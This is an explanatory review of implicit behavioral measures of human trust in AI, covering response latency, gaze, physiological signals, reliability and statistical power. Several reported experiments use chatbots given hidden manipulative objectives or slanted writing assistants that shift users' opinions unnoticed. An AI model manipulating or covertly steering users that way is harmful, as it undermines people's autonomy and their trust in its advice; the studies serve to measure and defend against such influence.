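# Implicit behavioral measures of human trust in AI and their validity

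## Trust, reliance, influence and the signals used to measure them

Researchers use implicit behavioral measures to infer how far people trust an AI system from what they do while using it, such as how long they take to answer or where they look. The practice comes largely from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field were investigating trust in factory controllers decades before chatbots. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers thirty years of this work and describes a move from questionnaires toward behavioral and bodily measures. These measures appeal to researchers largely because people's behavior sometimes suggests a change in trust when they report none.

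Suppose a loan officer asks an AI assistant about an application, and the assistant recommends refusal. She reads the recommendation, waits six seconds, checks the applicant's income, looks at the recommendation again and clicks "accept". She rates her trust in the assistant at 5 out of 7 both before and after the task.

Judging by the rating, her trust has not changed. She acted on the assistant's output, so she relied on it. We can't tell whether the assistant influenced her, because nobody knows what she would have decided alone.

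### How trust, reliance and influence come apart

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve her goals when she faces uncertainty and is vulnerable to the outcome. A loan officer who could verify an AI's answer with certainty, or who had nothing at stake, would not need to trust it. Lee and See place this attitude in a chain taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow.

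Other writers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Wong and colleagues cite a corpus of more than 300 definitions. The choice of definition affects measurement. If trust were a behavior, accepting advice would be trust by definition, and researchers could never find a person accepting advice from a system she distrusts.

Reliance is the behavior of acting on an AI's output or leaving a task to it. Walker, Forster and colleagues note in *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) that an observer can see reliance but not the level of trust behind it. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. In their example, an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but does not have time to switch it on.

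The opposite case, reliance without trust, is common. A busy operator may leave a task to a machine because there is no alternative. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which let them avoid the social barriers to asking a person. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern among software developers. In its survey of more than 49,000 people, use of AI tools rose while trust in them fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used or planned to use the tools and 46% distrusted their accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them were in both groups.

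Influence is the difference an AI makes to a judgment or an action, compared with what it would have been without the AI. A click on "accept" does not show this difference. A loan officer who accepts an assistant's advice to refuse an application may have meant to refuse it from the start, in which case she relied on the assistant but it did not influence her decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that studies that count only agreement between person and machine cannot separate advice that changed a person's answer from advice that happened to match it. One remedy is to ask for an answer before the advice and another after it. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used some multi-step procedure.

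People can also be influenced by a source they trust less. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to an online buyer for $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers were roughly 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after generous advice, and the stated source made no detectable difference to that gap. Participants still rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, at least when the advice was generous.

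The second experiment by Landes and colleagues is the stronger test because it lowered trust much further. Each of 490 participants answered a dilemma and then put questions to a chatbot, which gave useful replies to some and nonsense to others. In one case, it recommended daily interpretive dance to a person whose teammates were not doing their share. Trust ratings differed sharply between the groups. Participants then received advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from the chatbot but that the researchers had prepared beforehand. Selfish and generous advice moved answers about 24 points apart among people who had seen the good chatbot and about 29 points apart among those who had seen the bad one. The difference between these two gaps was well within sampling error. The chatbot's record may still have had a modest effect in either direction, but the experiment found no sign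 that lower trust protected anyone from influence.

A third experiment, with 663 people, showed influence without reliance. When the chatbot defended a selfish choice with absurd reasons, such as laptops becoming sentient, people's answers shifted about 7 points toward generosity. The researchers had not predicted this effect, so it needs replication. Still, it illustrates how an AI can change the judgment of someone who rejects its advice.

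*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern of trust and influence outside the UK. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that some researchers count such a shift as trusting behavior, while others discuss it as persuasion. Readers who see the claim that "behavior revealed trust" therefore have to check what the participants did.

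### Four families of measures

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, searched the literature up to June 2020 and listed 16 self-report, nine behavioral and four physiological measures. The behavioral group is worth splitting. Clicking "accept" is a choice the loan officer knows she is making, while the six seconds before it are a by-product. With that split, the families look like this:

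| Family | What researchers record | How often | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Ratings of trust, or of the system's reliability and honesty | Before and after a task; very short scales, dozens of times within it | Higher rating, more trust |
| Overt choices | Accepting, delegating, overriding or verifying | At each decision | More acceptance and less verifying, more trust |
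| Implicit behavior | Response latency; where and how long people look | Latency at each event; gaze on a scale of milliseconds | Latency depends on the task; more monitoring, less trust |
| Physiological signals | Sweat, heartbeat, electrical activity of the brain, blood oxygen in the brain | Throughout the task | Less stress, more trust; brain signals have no single reading |

Questionnaires vary most in how much effort they require from participants. The most widely used published scale, the Checklist for Trust, has 12 items, and researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the end. A 40-item scale for robots is practical only before and after the whole session. At the other extreme, participants press a button to indicate that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Questionnaires also vary in content. Everett and colleagues point out that many scales combine items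 about the user's attitude and items about the product, such as whether it is reliable, in a single score.

Overt choices, such as accepting or refusing an AI's advice, are already part of the task, so researchers can record them with just a log file. However, researchers often discard the timing of these choices. For example, they may reduce four acceptances and one refusal to a "trust rate" of 0.8, which doesn't show when the refusal occurred. Some studies count an acceptance only when the person had first chosen differently, which brings the measure closer to influence.

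Response latency is the time between a defined event, here the appearance of the recommendation, and the person's response. Kohn and colleagues report that researchers interpret a fast decision about advice as trust, because a doubtful person would stop to consider, but also interpret a slow reaction to an alarm as trust, because a person who leaves the monitoring to the machine is unprepared when it fails. Each interpretation makes sense for its own task but does not apply to the other, so latency cannot be scored as trust without knowing the task.

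Kohn and colleagues class gaze as a physiological measure, but they add that looking at an automated system serves the same purpose as monitoring or verifying it, which is a reason to group gaze with latency. In driving studies, for instance, researchers take more frequent looks at what the automation is doing as a sign of lower trust. The loan officer's second look could be read that way, but it could equally reflect a wish to reread a long sentence.

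The remaining signals come from the body and need sensors. Electrodes on the hand detect changes in the skin's conductivity as people sweat, which they do under stress, under a heavy mental load and in pleasant excitement. Researchers use heart rate on the assumption that a trusted partner lowers stress. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, and two other methods track blood oxygen in the brain, one with magnetic fields and the other with near-infrared light. None of these instruments measures trust directly, so researchers must decide in advance when trust is at stake and how the signal should change if trust changes.

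### Two meanings of "implicit"

Latency, gaze and bodily signals are often called implicit measures, a term that is easily misunderstood because "implicit" has several meanings. It can describe a procedure in which the researcher infers a state of mind from a response without asking about that state. It can also mean that the mental process behind the response is automatic or unconscious. Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, reviewed two decades of research on attitudes and found both uses, a third that refers to mental associations, and hybrids that combine the indirect procedure with the automatic process.

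The loan officer's pause is implicit in the procedural sense, because nobody asked her about trust during the timed task. She may know exactly why she paused, perhaps because the recommendation surprised her and she wanted to see the income figure again. The measure is indirect because of how the researcher obtained the evidence, which doesn't show what she can notice or control. To show that the process was unconscious, a researcher would have to test her awareness of it separately. Showing that it was automatic would take other evidence, for example that it persists when she tries to suppress it or is distracted. A reaction can be automatic without being unconscious, since people often notice reactions that they did not intend.

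Kohn and colleagues switch between the two senses. They describe response time as an automatic process that largely bypasses conscious thought, yet they explain slow decisions about advice by a desire to evaluate the options, which is deliberate. If behavior changes while questionnaire answers stay the same, that does not show that the behavior reflects something the person is unaware of. The two measures can also disagree because one is noisy or because they capture different things.

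### What the signals offer and what they must deliver

Implicit measures still have practical advantages. Trust can rise and fall within minutes, and a rating at the end of a session depends on memory. Asking more often interrupts the work and may change it. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which repeated use of a six-item questionnaire about mental workload raised that workload by 18%. A camera or timer can collect data without asking the person anything. Implicit measures also leave less room for self-presentation. An employee whose manager has just bought an AI assistant may prefer to report that she trusts it, but she will find it harder to make her gaze and heart rate match that report. She may still be able to control them to some extent, particularly her gaze, if she knows about the camera.

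In *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, Corneille and Gawronski (2024) argue that enthusiasm for implicit measures often rests on mistaken ideas about the faults of self-report, and that asking people is usually better. Their argument concerns psychology in general. For trust in machines, Kohn and colleagues recommend combining self-report with behavioral measures to help separate trust from other causes of behavior, such as workload.

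The dispute is about reliability, construct validity and predictive validity, which any measure needs. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. If the loan officer pauses for six seconds over a case on Monday and one second over an equivalent case on Tuesday, though neither she nor the assistant has changed, a single pause is weak evidence about her. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended attribute. Her pauses could be perfectly repeatable and still measure how fast she reads rather than her trust. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later, separately measured outcome, such as whether she overrides the assistant next month when it is wrong.

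Questionnaires do not automatically pass these tests. Everett and colleagues list validation work for twelve trust scales, in which predictive validity appears three times and test-retest reliability once. Walker and colleagues find that methods for quantifying trust often lack objectivity, reliability and validity. An unchanged rating is therefore weak evidence that the assistant had no effect on the loan officer. It remains to be shown whether her six seconds and her second look are better evidence that the assistant changed her trust or her judgment.

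## What it can mean when a questionnaire shows no effect

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 100 loan officers to use one of two versions of its AI assistant, one with confidently worded recommendations and one with neutrally worded ones. Officers with the confident version pause more briefly before accepting a recommendation, but both groups give the assistant the same average trust rating. The bank's researchers conclude that the confident wording influenced the officers without their knowledge.

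Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The wording changed a signal, here the length of the pause.
2. The wording did not change the trust ratings.
3. The signal reflects trust in the assistant, or the assistant's influence.
4. Officers who noticed a change in themselves, and were willing to report it, would have given different ratings.
5. Therefore the signal detected an influence that the officers could not or would not report.

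Random assignment supports the claim about the pause, because only the wording and chance should make the groups differ. It gives much less support to the other claims. A difference in ratings can be real without reaching statistical significance. A shorter pause may only mean that confident sentences are quicker to read. The questionnaire may measure something other than what changed, or be given too late. The phrase "could not or would not" also combines two separate findings, because an officer may be unaware of an influence or may prefer not to admit it.

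### Influence that people fail to notice

People sometimes misjudge how much an AI has influenced them. The best evidence comes from experiments that compared their opinions with those of a control group.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to argue for one side and did not tell the writers. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The average opinion shifted by 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d). An assistant that criticized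 social media shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction.

The researchers then asked the assisted writers whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of those whose views matched the assistant's agreed, as did about 20% of those whose views differed. Most found the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that participants changed their answers to please the researchers.

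These figures are weaker evidence of unawareness than they look. A rise from 35% to 45% could come from as few as one person in ten changing their answer, and more people than that reported an influence. Those who were influenced may therefore have been among those who reported it. A comparison between groups can't show whether they were, because it doesn't identify which individuals the assistant influenced. A side finding is stronger evidence of unawareness. At the end of the study, participants recalled what they had thought about social media before it began, and the assistant's slant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Since random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, some people had probably misremembered their earlier opinion.

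In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave each participant advice written by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants then judged a dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The advice shifted their judgments, but when asked, 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

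The researchers used these answers to work out what each person believed she would have decided alone. If people could subtract the effect of the advice, these hypothetical judgments would have been the same on average whichever advice they had read. But the hypothetical judgments followed the advice, in most comparisons about as strongly as the actual ones did. At least some participants were therefore wrong about what they would have decided alone. This is better evidence than a low rate of reported influence, because it shows an error in the reports themselves.

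This evidence has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as preregistered, analyzed only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who disagreed with the advice may have been more likely to misremember it, and excluding them would make the advice look more influential than it was. Participants' denials that the advice influenced them may also partly reflect self-image. Only 67% thought other people would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

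A later experiment led by Cornell University researchers extends the writing result to other issues. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that participants answered survey questions on subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered slanted suggestions. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's position, even when they used none of the suggested text, and they tended not to notice the slant or the change in their views. Warnings before or after the task did not reduce the shift.

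### How much people can know about what influenced them

AI influence is easy to notice when people change an answer they have just given. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They did so on about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for an opinion before the writing task, in case stating one made people stick to it, so their participants had no earlier answer to compare with the later one.

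*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic account of why people misreport what influenced them. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people work out a plausible one from their general ideas about what influences people, and they are right only when those ideas happen to fit the case. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

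Ben Newell and David Shanks challenged this reading in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They suggested that the shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. In that case, position affected only the order of the comparisons, and shoppers who denied choosing by position were describing their reasons correctly. Newell and Shanks hold that to test awareness fairly, researchers have to ask about whatever drove the choice while people still remember it.

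Their reply fits the writing experiment well. Suppose the assistant suggests that social media helps isolated people find friends, and this convinces the writer. She can later report accurately that this point convinced her, but she can't observe that another assistant would have made a different point, which might also have convinced her. People can't detect this kind of influence through introspection, so researchers have to compare people who had the AI with people who did not.

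Jakesch et al. and Krügel et al. both detected the influence by asking people what they thought and comparing the answers across groups, without timers or eye trackers. So the best evidence that people underreport an AI's influence comes from self-reports of opinion, and it counts specifically against questions that ask people what caused their opinions.

### Manipulation and awareness in conversations

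Two experiments with manipulative chatbots are closer to everyday use but provide less evidence about awareness. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical financial or emotional problems with an AI agent. The neutral agent served the user's interests, while the manipulative agents had a hidden aim of promoting harmful options. In the emotional scenarios, choices shifted toward a harmful option in about 42% of cases with a manipulative agent and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figure was around 60% with the manipulative agents. The paper gives 28% in one place and 36% in another for the neutral agent, but the gap is large either way.

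If trust drove this susceptibility, people who reported more trust in AI should have made more harmful shifts. Sabour and colleagues found this link only in the financial scenarios, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They concluded that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation because helpfulness ratings stayed high, but they did not ask whether the agent seemed to have a hidden motive. In the financial scenarios, 13% of participants with the simpler manipulative agent mentioned one unprompted, as did 29% of those with the agent that also used established psychological tactics. No one with the neutral agent did. The share who suspected something was probably higher than the share who mentioned it.

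*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against manipulation. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or praising one hotel much more warmly than another. A control group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the tactics beforehand. The remaining two saw an animated dog that barked and showed a prompt to think again when software detected a tactic. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, and the other had to answer it in writing.

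Only the dismissible warning clearly changed behavior. The control group followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the group that saw this warning. Half of the control group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of the warned group. Yet the warned group did not report more manipulation. They rated its presence at 3.12 on average on a 7-point scale, and the control group rated it at 3.51. With 30 people in each group, the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference (warned minus control) of about -1.1 to 0.3 points. Despite the small groups, the study therefore gives fairly good evidence against a sizeable increase in reported awareness.

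Participants may still have been aware that the warning influenced them. They saw a dog bark and read a prompt about the message in front of them, so someone who then picked the cheaper hotel may have known why. The awareness question covered manipulation across the whole session, and a person can heed a warning about one hotel without concluding that the session was full of manipulation. Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, and 80% never did, but those with the dog had little reason to flag a message it had already marked.

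### Trust and reliance as separate things

A rating and a behavior can also diverge because trust and reliance are different things, and one can change without the other.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed how strongly trust correlates with reliance (which they call "dependence") and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. An earlier review in Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), found a weighted average correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust would then account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

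The correlations behind that average range from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest comes from an experiment with six people. Several studies also contributed more than one correlation from the same participants. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) likewise cites one study that found a strong relationship between self-reported trust and behavior and others that found considerable gaps. Measurement error in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero, so the underlying relation is probably somewhat stronger than 0.15.

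Recent experiments with AI advice give similar figures. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 73% of the time. Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35), and equally weakly with how often they abandoned their first answer when the AI disagreed. The two behavioral measures correlated with each other at 0.70.

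A low correlation across people does not show which measure will respond when researchers change the AI. For example, a more accurate assistant could raise every officer's trust by one point and every officer's acceptance rate by ten percentage points, even if the most trusting officers were never the ones who accepted the most advice. Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. The questionnaire was the more responsive measure in those experiments, which counts against the assumption that behavior registers changes that ratings miss. Similarly, when Landes and colleagues made a chatbot talk nonsense, trust ratings fell sharply but there was no detectable fall in the chatbot's influence.

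Behavior can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with trust. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked less at an automated task as their workload rose, while their trust ratings stayed the same. The obvious explanation is that they were busy. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colors in a display, saw a machine's estimate and then gave a second one. The usual score for such tasks is the weight of advice, calculated as

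(second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A loan officer who puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, hears 40% from the assistant and settles on 26% has a weight of advice of 0.3. Love and colleagues found that a simple rule, averaging the two estimates, best described most people's answers. Someone who follows this rule will move toward the assistant's figure in case after case because she believes two estimates are better than one. The assistant influences her answers, and she may be fully aware of this, but her trust in the assistant need not have changed.

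### Questions that miss the change

A questionnaire can also miss a change in trust that people would have been willing to report. This probably happened in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Besides awareness, they measured trust with a 12-item scale of attitudes toward artificial intelligence, and average scores did not differ significantly among the five groups even though compliance did. The scale covers AI in general, and a participant who has learned to doubt one chatbot's hotel tips has little reason to change her view of the whole technology. People with higher scores did comply somewhat more (r = 0.22), so the scale may capture a broad outlook that affects how people act but does not change after a single session.

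Self-reports can, however, change along with influence when the questions are about the system people have just used. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labeled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained its likely motives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of people without the labels. They also rated the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned, and its advice as more biased. The labels gave people more information than a barking dog does, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the questionnaire.

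A questionnaire can show no overall effect when a change raises trust in one group and lowers it in another. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, half of the participants had to make a first decision before they saw the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice at once. This difference had no overall effect on reported trust. Among participants who also saw explanations of the AI's predictions, however, those who decided first reported more trust (3.34 against 3.09 on a 5-point scale). Among participants who saw no explanations, those who decided first reported slightly less (3.20 against 3.25). The statistical test for this reversal was significant.

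A questionnaire given at the end of a session can also miss a brief loss of trust, since people may have forgotten it by then. To test this, researchers could ask some participants when the signal changes and others at the end. They could also include a condition that should lower ratings on any adequate trust scale, such as an assistant that makes obvious mistakes. If ratings fall for that assistant and stay level for the confidently worded one, the scale could at least show a change.

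### Questions that change the behavior

Asking people about trust might itself change how they use the AI, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. An officer who has just rated her trust at 6 out of 7 may accept more recommendations to be consistent, or the question may make her more cautious. This can happen only if the question comes before or during the task. To create a false dissociation, the question must also affect one group more than the other. If it makes everyone equally more careful, the difference between the groups stays the same.

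Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested for the effect with 149 people who classified visual patterns with an AI's help. Participants answered a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of decisions. Neither the questionnaire's timing nor its length changed how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. The correlations between trust and reliance were again low, and people's reliance matched the reliability the researchers had told them to expect.

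This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who use ordinary trust scales. If about 75 people answered early and 75 late, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.46 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Other kinds of questions do change behavior. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates reasoning tasks, some with ChatGPT available. Students who freely consulted it accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations. Students who also answered a short reflection prompt before their final answer accepted 39.7%. The reflection group also reported their reliance on ChatGPT more accurately, with a calibration score of 0.59 against 0.41. This suggests that people sometimes misjudge an AI's influence because they aren't paying attention to it, and that they can correct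 the error. Ren cautions that awareness and acceptance of bad advice were not independent measures, so the experiment doesn't show that better awareness caused the better decisions. Requiring people to reflect also doesn't always change their behavior. Participants who had to write a reply to the barking dog followed the chatbot 63.0% of the time, not significantly different from the control group.

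Researchers often measure the influence of advice by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, but this may also change how much they rely on it. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the odds of accepting incorrect advice were about 1.6 times as high for people who gave a first answer as for those who saw the advice immediately. Earlier research had found that giving a first answer made people less likely to follow wrong advice, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

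### Two noisy measures

The explanations so far assume that the rating and the signal responded differently, but they may not have. Suppose that confident wording affects both the officers' pauses and their trust ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect, and that the bank compares two groups of 50 officers. Each test then has a power of about 32%, meaning that it has about a 32% chance of producing a statistically significant result given an effect of that size.

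If the random errors in the two measures are independent, multiplying the chances gives the results that the bank would see if it ran the same study many times:

| | Rating significant | Rating not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Pause significant | 10% | 22% |
| Pause not significant | 22% | 46% |

About 22% of such studies would find an effect on the pause and none on the rating, even though the wording affected both equally. Among the studies that found an effect on the pause, 68% would find none on the rating. Just as many studies would find an effect on the rating and none on the pause, but that result doesn't suggest hidden influence, and researchers may be less inclined to write about it.

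Recording more signals makes the problem worse. With three signals that all have the same true effect and independent errors, the chance that at least one is significant while the rating is not rises to about 47%. Larger groups help, but slowly. Reaching 80% power for an effect of this size takes about 175 people per group, and even then 16% of studies would find a significant effect on the pause but not on the rating. If the errors in the measures are positively correlated, as they may be when the measures come from the same people, the chances of these mismatched results are lower.

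Researchers who want to claim a dissociation should therefore test the difference between the two effects directly. They can express both measures in standard deviations, with higher values meaning more trust, and test whether the wording changed one more than the other. Suppose the bank finds an effect of 0.45 on the pause (p = 0.03) and 0.25 on the rating (p = 0.21). Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.20. With 50 people per group and independent errors, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.35 to 0.75, so the bank has no good evidence that the wording affected the two measures differently.

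By this standard, the dissociation that Poonsiriwong and colleagues report is solid. The dismissible warning lowered compliance by almost one standard deviation, while reported awareness moved slightly in the unexpected direction. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise, even with 30 people per group.

A direct comparison still does not show that the wording left the ratings unchanged. For that, researchers use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, for example 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect and check whether all of it lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If it does, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than the one they chose. If part of the interval lies outside that range, they cannot rule out a larger effect.

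With 50 people per group, the interval extends about 0.33 standard deviations to each side of the result, so the bank's study could not pass this test even if the two groups' average ratings were identical. It would need about 190 officers per group to have an 80% chance of passing when the wording truly has no effect on ratings. Many studies that report "no effect" on trust are too small to support that claim.

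### Drivers' hands and drivers' ratings

A study of automated driving shows how several of these problems can affect a single result. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, analyzed videos of 25 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself the same way for everyone, but one group was told to supervise it actively and the other only to be ready to take over on request. The researchers scored the drivers' hand positions around the time of a collision alert, from 1 (hands at rest) to 5 (a hand at the top of the wheel). Following earlier work, they took higher hand positions as a sign of lower trust.

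The active group averaged 3.60 and the passive group 2.45, a significant difference (p = 0.007). The groups did not differ significantly on either of two trust questionnaires. Petkac and colleagues conclude that behavior may reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires don't measure. They suggest that the drivers' memory of their trust may have faded by the time they rated it, but say they have no direct evidence of this.

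The instructions offer a simpler explanation. The researchers told the active group, but not the passive group, to keep their hands on the steering wheel, so hands higher on the wheel may show only that people did as they were told. Petkac and colleagues name compliance with instructions as a limitation, but they discuss it for the passive group, which was to take over when the system asked.

It is also doubtful that the measures disagreed. The ratings and the hand positions seem to have come from the same people. The paper attributes the ratings to an earlier publication on the same experiment, which had 48 drivers, but the reported statistics fit a sample of 25. On both questionnaires the active group reported less trust, which is consistent with the interpretation of its hand positions. On one questionnaire the averages were 6.88 and 8.53 (p = 0.19). If the groups were about equal in size,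 that is a difference of around 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for hand position. With so few drivers, the two effects are not clearly different.

Correlations within the sample do not support the hand measure. Hand position was significantly related to only one part of the two questionnaires, and only in the passive group. Drivers in that group who held their hands higher reported less distrust (r = −0.65), whereas the scoring assumes that higher hands mean more distrust. With about a dozen people, this result could be due to chance, and it is not evidence that hand position reveals distrust that drivers fail to report.

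### What a null self-report allows researchers to conclude

A null result from a well-designed study can support a definite claim about the question people answered. Suppose the bank repeats its experiment with 200 officers per group and finds that average trust ratings differ by 0.05 points on the 7-point scale. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the 90% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.25 points. If the bank had decided beforehand that differences below 0.36 points would not matter, it can conclude that the confident wording had no important effect on average rated trust in this assistant when the officers answered. The wording may still have led some officers to trust the assistant more and others to trust it less.

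The bank can test separately whether the assistant influenced lending by giving the same applications to officers who have no assistant. If those officers refuse 20% of the applications and officers with the assistant refuse 30%, the assistant influenced decisions, whatever anyone's trust rating was. The bank could then ask the officers who had the assistant which applications they would have refused on their own. If they named 29% of the applications, they would be underestimating the assistant's influence, much as the people who read ChatGPT's moral advice did. Neither finding depends on how long the officers paused. The pauses would become useful if the bank could show that they predict which officers the assistant influenced or which decisions it changed.

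## Whether the signals are repeatable enough

Pauses can help the bank work out which loan officers the assistant influenced only if the differences between officers are consistent. Reliability expresses this consistency as a number:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

True variance is how much the officers' average pauses would vary if each officer handled an unlimited number of comparable applications. Error variance comes from timing each officer on only some of those applications. If the measured averages have a variance of 4, and 3 of that is true variance, reliability is 0.75.

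Scores with the same amount of error can have high or low reliability. In *Reliability and statistical power*, Krajcsi (2026) distinguishes absolute reliability, the amount of noise, from relative reliability, the noise compared with the differences among people. Suppose the bank tested only officers with similar habits, so true variance fell from 3 to 1 while error variance stayed at 1. Reliability would drop to 0.5 even though the timing was as precise as before. A reliability figure therefore describes the scores of a particular group on a particular task and may not hold for other groups or tasks.

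### How researchers estimate reliability

Nobody can observe true variance directly, so researchers measure people twice and see how well the two sets of scores agree. In the split-half method, they divide one session into two halves, usually the odd and even trials, and correlate people's averages. Each half has only half the data, so this correlation understates the reliability of the whole. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

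full reliability = 2 × half correlation ÷ (1 + half correlation)

A correlation of 0.60 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.75.

In the test-retest method, people repeat the whole task days or weeks later. Any change in between is treated as error, but trust should change with experience. Walker and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 15 people drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their reported trust rose steeply after the first drive and leveled off after the fifth. If some drivers gained trust faster than others, a low correlation between the first and fifth drives would reflect real change. So split-half reliability is the better check on a measure of someone's trust during a session, though a claim that the person is habitually trusting also needs a retest.

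### Strong effects, weak individual scores

The bank might measure pauses to find out whether confident wording speeds officers up on average, or to identify the officers it affects most. A measure can work well for the first purpose and badly for the second. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) showed this with seven well-known psychological tasks, which students completed twice, about three weeks apart.

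In the Stroop task, people name the color a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue. In the flanker task, they report the direction of an arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. The score in both tasks is the average response time on conflicting trials minus the average on matching ones. Where the table gives two figures for one score, they come from separate groups of students.

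| Score | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|
| Response time in a single condition (six of the seven tasks) | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Slowing caused by a conflicting word (Stroop) | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Slowing caused by conflicting arrows (flanker) | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Speed gained from a correct cue to a target's location | 0.70 |
| Speed gained when small numbers go with the left hand and large ones with the right | 0.22 |
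| Impulsivity questionnaire | 0.70 to 0.91 |

The Stroop effect is about as dependable as any in psychology. Hedge and colleagues cite a project in which every attempt to replicate it succeeded. But Stroop scores ranked the same students less consistently than the questionnaire did.

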